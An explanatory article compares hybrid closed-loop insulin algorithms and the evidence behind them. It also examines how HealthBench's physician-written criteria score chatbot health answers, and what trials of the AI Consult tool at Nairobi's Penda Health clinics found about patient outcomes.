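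Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, note that no randomised trial has directly compared commercial hybrid systems. The nearest substitute is a network meta-analysis, which compares devices indirectly through the treatments each was tested against. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review from September 2026, cites one covering 28 randomised trials. In that analysis, the 780G had the highest time in range, ahead of Control-IQ. All the systems reduced time below range, and their rates of severe hypoglycaemia were similar.

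It would be wrong to count this as a win for fuzzy logic. The PID algorithm does part of the 780G's work, and users can choose a target as low as 100 mg/dL, which may matter as much as how the program reaches it. The order also changes with the evidence. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, lists trials in children that had no control group:

| System | Children | Time in range, before and after | Time below range, before and after |
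|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G (PID and fuzzy logic) | 35, aged 2–6 | 58.3%, 66.6% | 3.0%, 3.2% |
| Omnipod 5 (model-predictive) | 80, aged 2–5 | 57.2%, 68.1% | 3.4%, 2.5% |
| Omnipod 5 (model-predictive) | 112, aged 6–13 | 52.5%, 68.0% | 2.2%, 1.8% |

In the youngest children, Omnipod 5 produced a larger improvement and also reduced low glucose. The trials took place in different countries, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants received.

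Records from ordinary clinics have similar problems. *Discordant real‐world glycaemic outcomes with Omnipod™ 5 and MiniMed™ 780G in adults* covers 129 people, with a median age of 35 for Omnipod 5 users and 50 for 780G users. The Omnipod 5 users also started with less time in range (42% against 48%), and the two groups wore different makes of sensor. If one make reads slightly high, the two pumps' results will look different even when the patients' blood glucose is the same. *Long‐Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Fisker, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compared 139 users of Control-IQ and the 780G. The two groups' average glucose had been almost identical before they started, but the Control-IQ users' sensors were working for more of the time.

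A fair test would run two programs on the same pump and sensor. If time in range varies between users with a standard deviation σ of 12 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ of 3 points requires about

16σ²/δ² = 16 × 144/9 = 256

people in each group. That is feasible, but manufacturers sell whole systems and have little reason to pay for a trial of the program alone.

### Why insulin suits both rules and forecasts

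Clinicians' rules have a good chance of working here because the task largely meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. A sensor takes nearly 300 readings a day, and a clinician reviewing the records can see what followed each dose from a few hours of glucose data. The program decides only how much insulin to give, and with three inputs at five levels each, an expert's rules need to cover only 125 combinations.

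A forecast helps because insulin acts slowly. Even fast-acting insulin takes an hour or more to have its full effect, and a meal can raise glucose sooner than that. If the user reports a meal, a model can calculate the rise before it begins, whereas rules based only on the sensor can't respond until glucose changes. As with worn brakes, engineers can also account for a change, such as a switch to a faster insulin, by adjusting one part of the model.

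Neither method can correct for a fault that doesn't appear in its data. If the tube from the pump is blocked, a forecasting program and rules that use the pump's records both count insulin that never reached the body, and the forecasting program predicts that glucose will fall. But the next readings will show glucose still rising, so the program can sound an alarm, whereas a chatbot usually gets no such reading after giving a patient bad advice.

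### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to measure how well language models answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test for Chinese medicine, AI models generated most of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, typically about 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

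Every criterion carries points, which are negative for things a reply should not do. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, describe the calculation:

score = Σ pᵢmᵢ / P⁺

Here pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, mᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, and P⁺ is the total of all the positive points. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and a physician has written these criteria:

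| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently | 10 | Yes |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding and easy to wake | 5 | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −9 | Yes |

The reply scores (10 + 3 − 9)/18, or 22%. Without the aspirin recommendation, it would score 72%. If it kept that recommendation but also asked about feeding, it would score 50%, because good elements can offset a dangerous one. *ClinConsensus* instead requires a reply to meet enough of its 30 criteria.

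The formula doesn't include what the parent does next or whether the baby recovers, so the physician has to foresee both when choosing the points. The −9 for aspirin is probably sound because it reflects medical knowledge built up from what happened to real children. Whether plain language deserves 3 points depends on how parents behave after reading a reply, which physicians rarely see.

### Where physicians disagree

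Physicians also checked whether replies met the criteria, which shows how consistent their judgements are. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh or lenient graders. Nearly 82% of the variation depended on the particular case or on chance.

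Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement among the physicians. When a conversation lacked context or had an ambiguous question, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds hardly changed when medicine itself had no clear answer. Physicians seem to agree fairly well about what is medically unknown, but less well about how to reply to someone whose condition they can't see, which in control terms means judging an action without knowing the state. Still, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

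GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat the average physician's agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes. This supports using the model's verdicts as a cheap substitute for physicians' verdicts, but not as evidence about patients' health.

### Newer tests and higher scores

Several tests now use the same method:

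| Test | Conversations or cases | Criteria | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | – |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 1,135 | Tests help with clinicians' own work |
| LiveMedBench | 2,756 | 16,702 | Guards against models having seen the cases in training |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 | 5,262 | Covers eleven languages; 39% of criteria are penalties |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 | 75,000 | Uses Chinese cases and a threshold |

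Dixit and Hosseini examined how the wording of criteria affects scores. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional give full points for doing "at least one of" several things. When Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate items, each worth a share of the points, the same replies scored 8 to 16 percentage points lower in the affected conversations. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of" several things raised scores by 19 points, because replies could now earn partial credit. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the test can still be used to compare models by its own standard. Absolute scores mean less, because they depend on choices that the physicians may not have thought about.

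The wording of criteria matters more when developers use them as a reward in training, as *Health-SCORE* proposes, because a criterion that asks for "at least one of" several actions gives the model no extra reward for doing two.

OpenAI reports that HealthBench scores rose from 32% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 67% for GPT-5, an August 2025 model, when it reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares replies from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with replies that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's replies higher on every quality they assessed. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example replies for the company. The announcement gives no figures on what happened to patients.

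### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. During each visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

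*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians judged the notes. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When language models judged the same visits, the reduction in treatment errors was larger (22% according to GPT-4.1), so using them in place of physicians would have made the tool look more effective.

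In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The study reports one diagnostic error avoided for every 18.1 visits, a 16% reduction, so roughly a third of visits without the tool must have had a diagnostic error. Over 95% of patients in that group still felt better, since many illnesses in primary care pass whatever the clinician writes down.

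The physicians also rated only the written record. A tool that reminds officers to record a patient's history will reduce errors in that record, even when the officer had already asked the questions.

### A randomised trial

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

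| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. For treatment failure, the adjusted result favours the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and officers, which matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with more treatment failures also had more AI-group patients, the raw figures would hide a benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

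Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits again preferred the work done with AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But when the researchers checked specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure, they found no improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the language model.

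Officers often didn't follow the advice fully. An expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their decision was justified in only 28%. Good advice can't help a patient if the clinician doesn't follow it, and a score like HealthBench's doesn't measure whether clinicians do.

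The trial therefore shows that a tool can improve experts' ratings of care without measurably improving patients' health. It doesn't show that the advice was useless, because treatment failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, Penda already had high standards, and two weeks is too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Such cases may matter a great deal to a few patients without changing the 14-day average.

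### When patients ask for themselves

When no clinician is involved, even more depends on the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people invented medical scenarios and had some of them consult a language model. The ten scenarios ranged from a cold to bleeding on the brain. Reuters (2026) reports that people who used a model made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search. The models did much better when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Patients may leave out an important symptom or misread the answer, and a test that starts from a finished conversation can miss both problems.

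Nobody in that study was ill. Trials with patients have mostly concerned long-term conditions, and their results vary. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management*, a review from September 2026, found five studies that measured blood pressure. Three showed no significant benefit from the chatbot. In the fourth, patients in the programme were 16% more likely than those receiving usual care to have their blood pressure under control after a year. The fifth study followed a single patient.

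In *Interactive Virtual Assistant for Health Promotion Among Older Adults*, older adults with type 2 diabetes used a smart-speaker assistant for 12 weeks. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous two or three months, was then 7.56%, compared with 8.04% for those who received usual care. So a conversational system can improve a physical measure of health. But these trials compared an assistant with usual care, so they don't show whether physicians' ratings identify the assistants that help most.

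To test whether a model that scores much higher on HealthBench improves patients' health, researchers could randomise clinicians between a version of AI Consult that uses such a model and one that uses GPT-4o. Penda built the tool so that it can switch models easily. Deaths and hospital admissions are too rare to be a practical outcome, since detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Blood pressure changes within weeks, and any clinic can measure it. If its standard deviation between patients is 15 mmHg, the formula used for insulin pumps gives 400 patients per group to detect a difference of 3 mmHg. The trial would need somewhat more patients than that because those who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. The patients would also have to receive treatment. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, clinical officers newly diagnosed 285 people with high blood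 pressure, and only 59 of them started taking medication for it.
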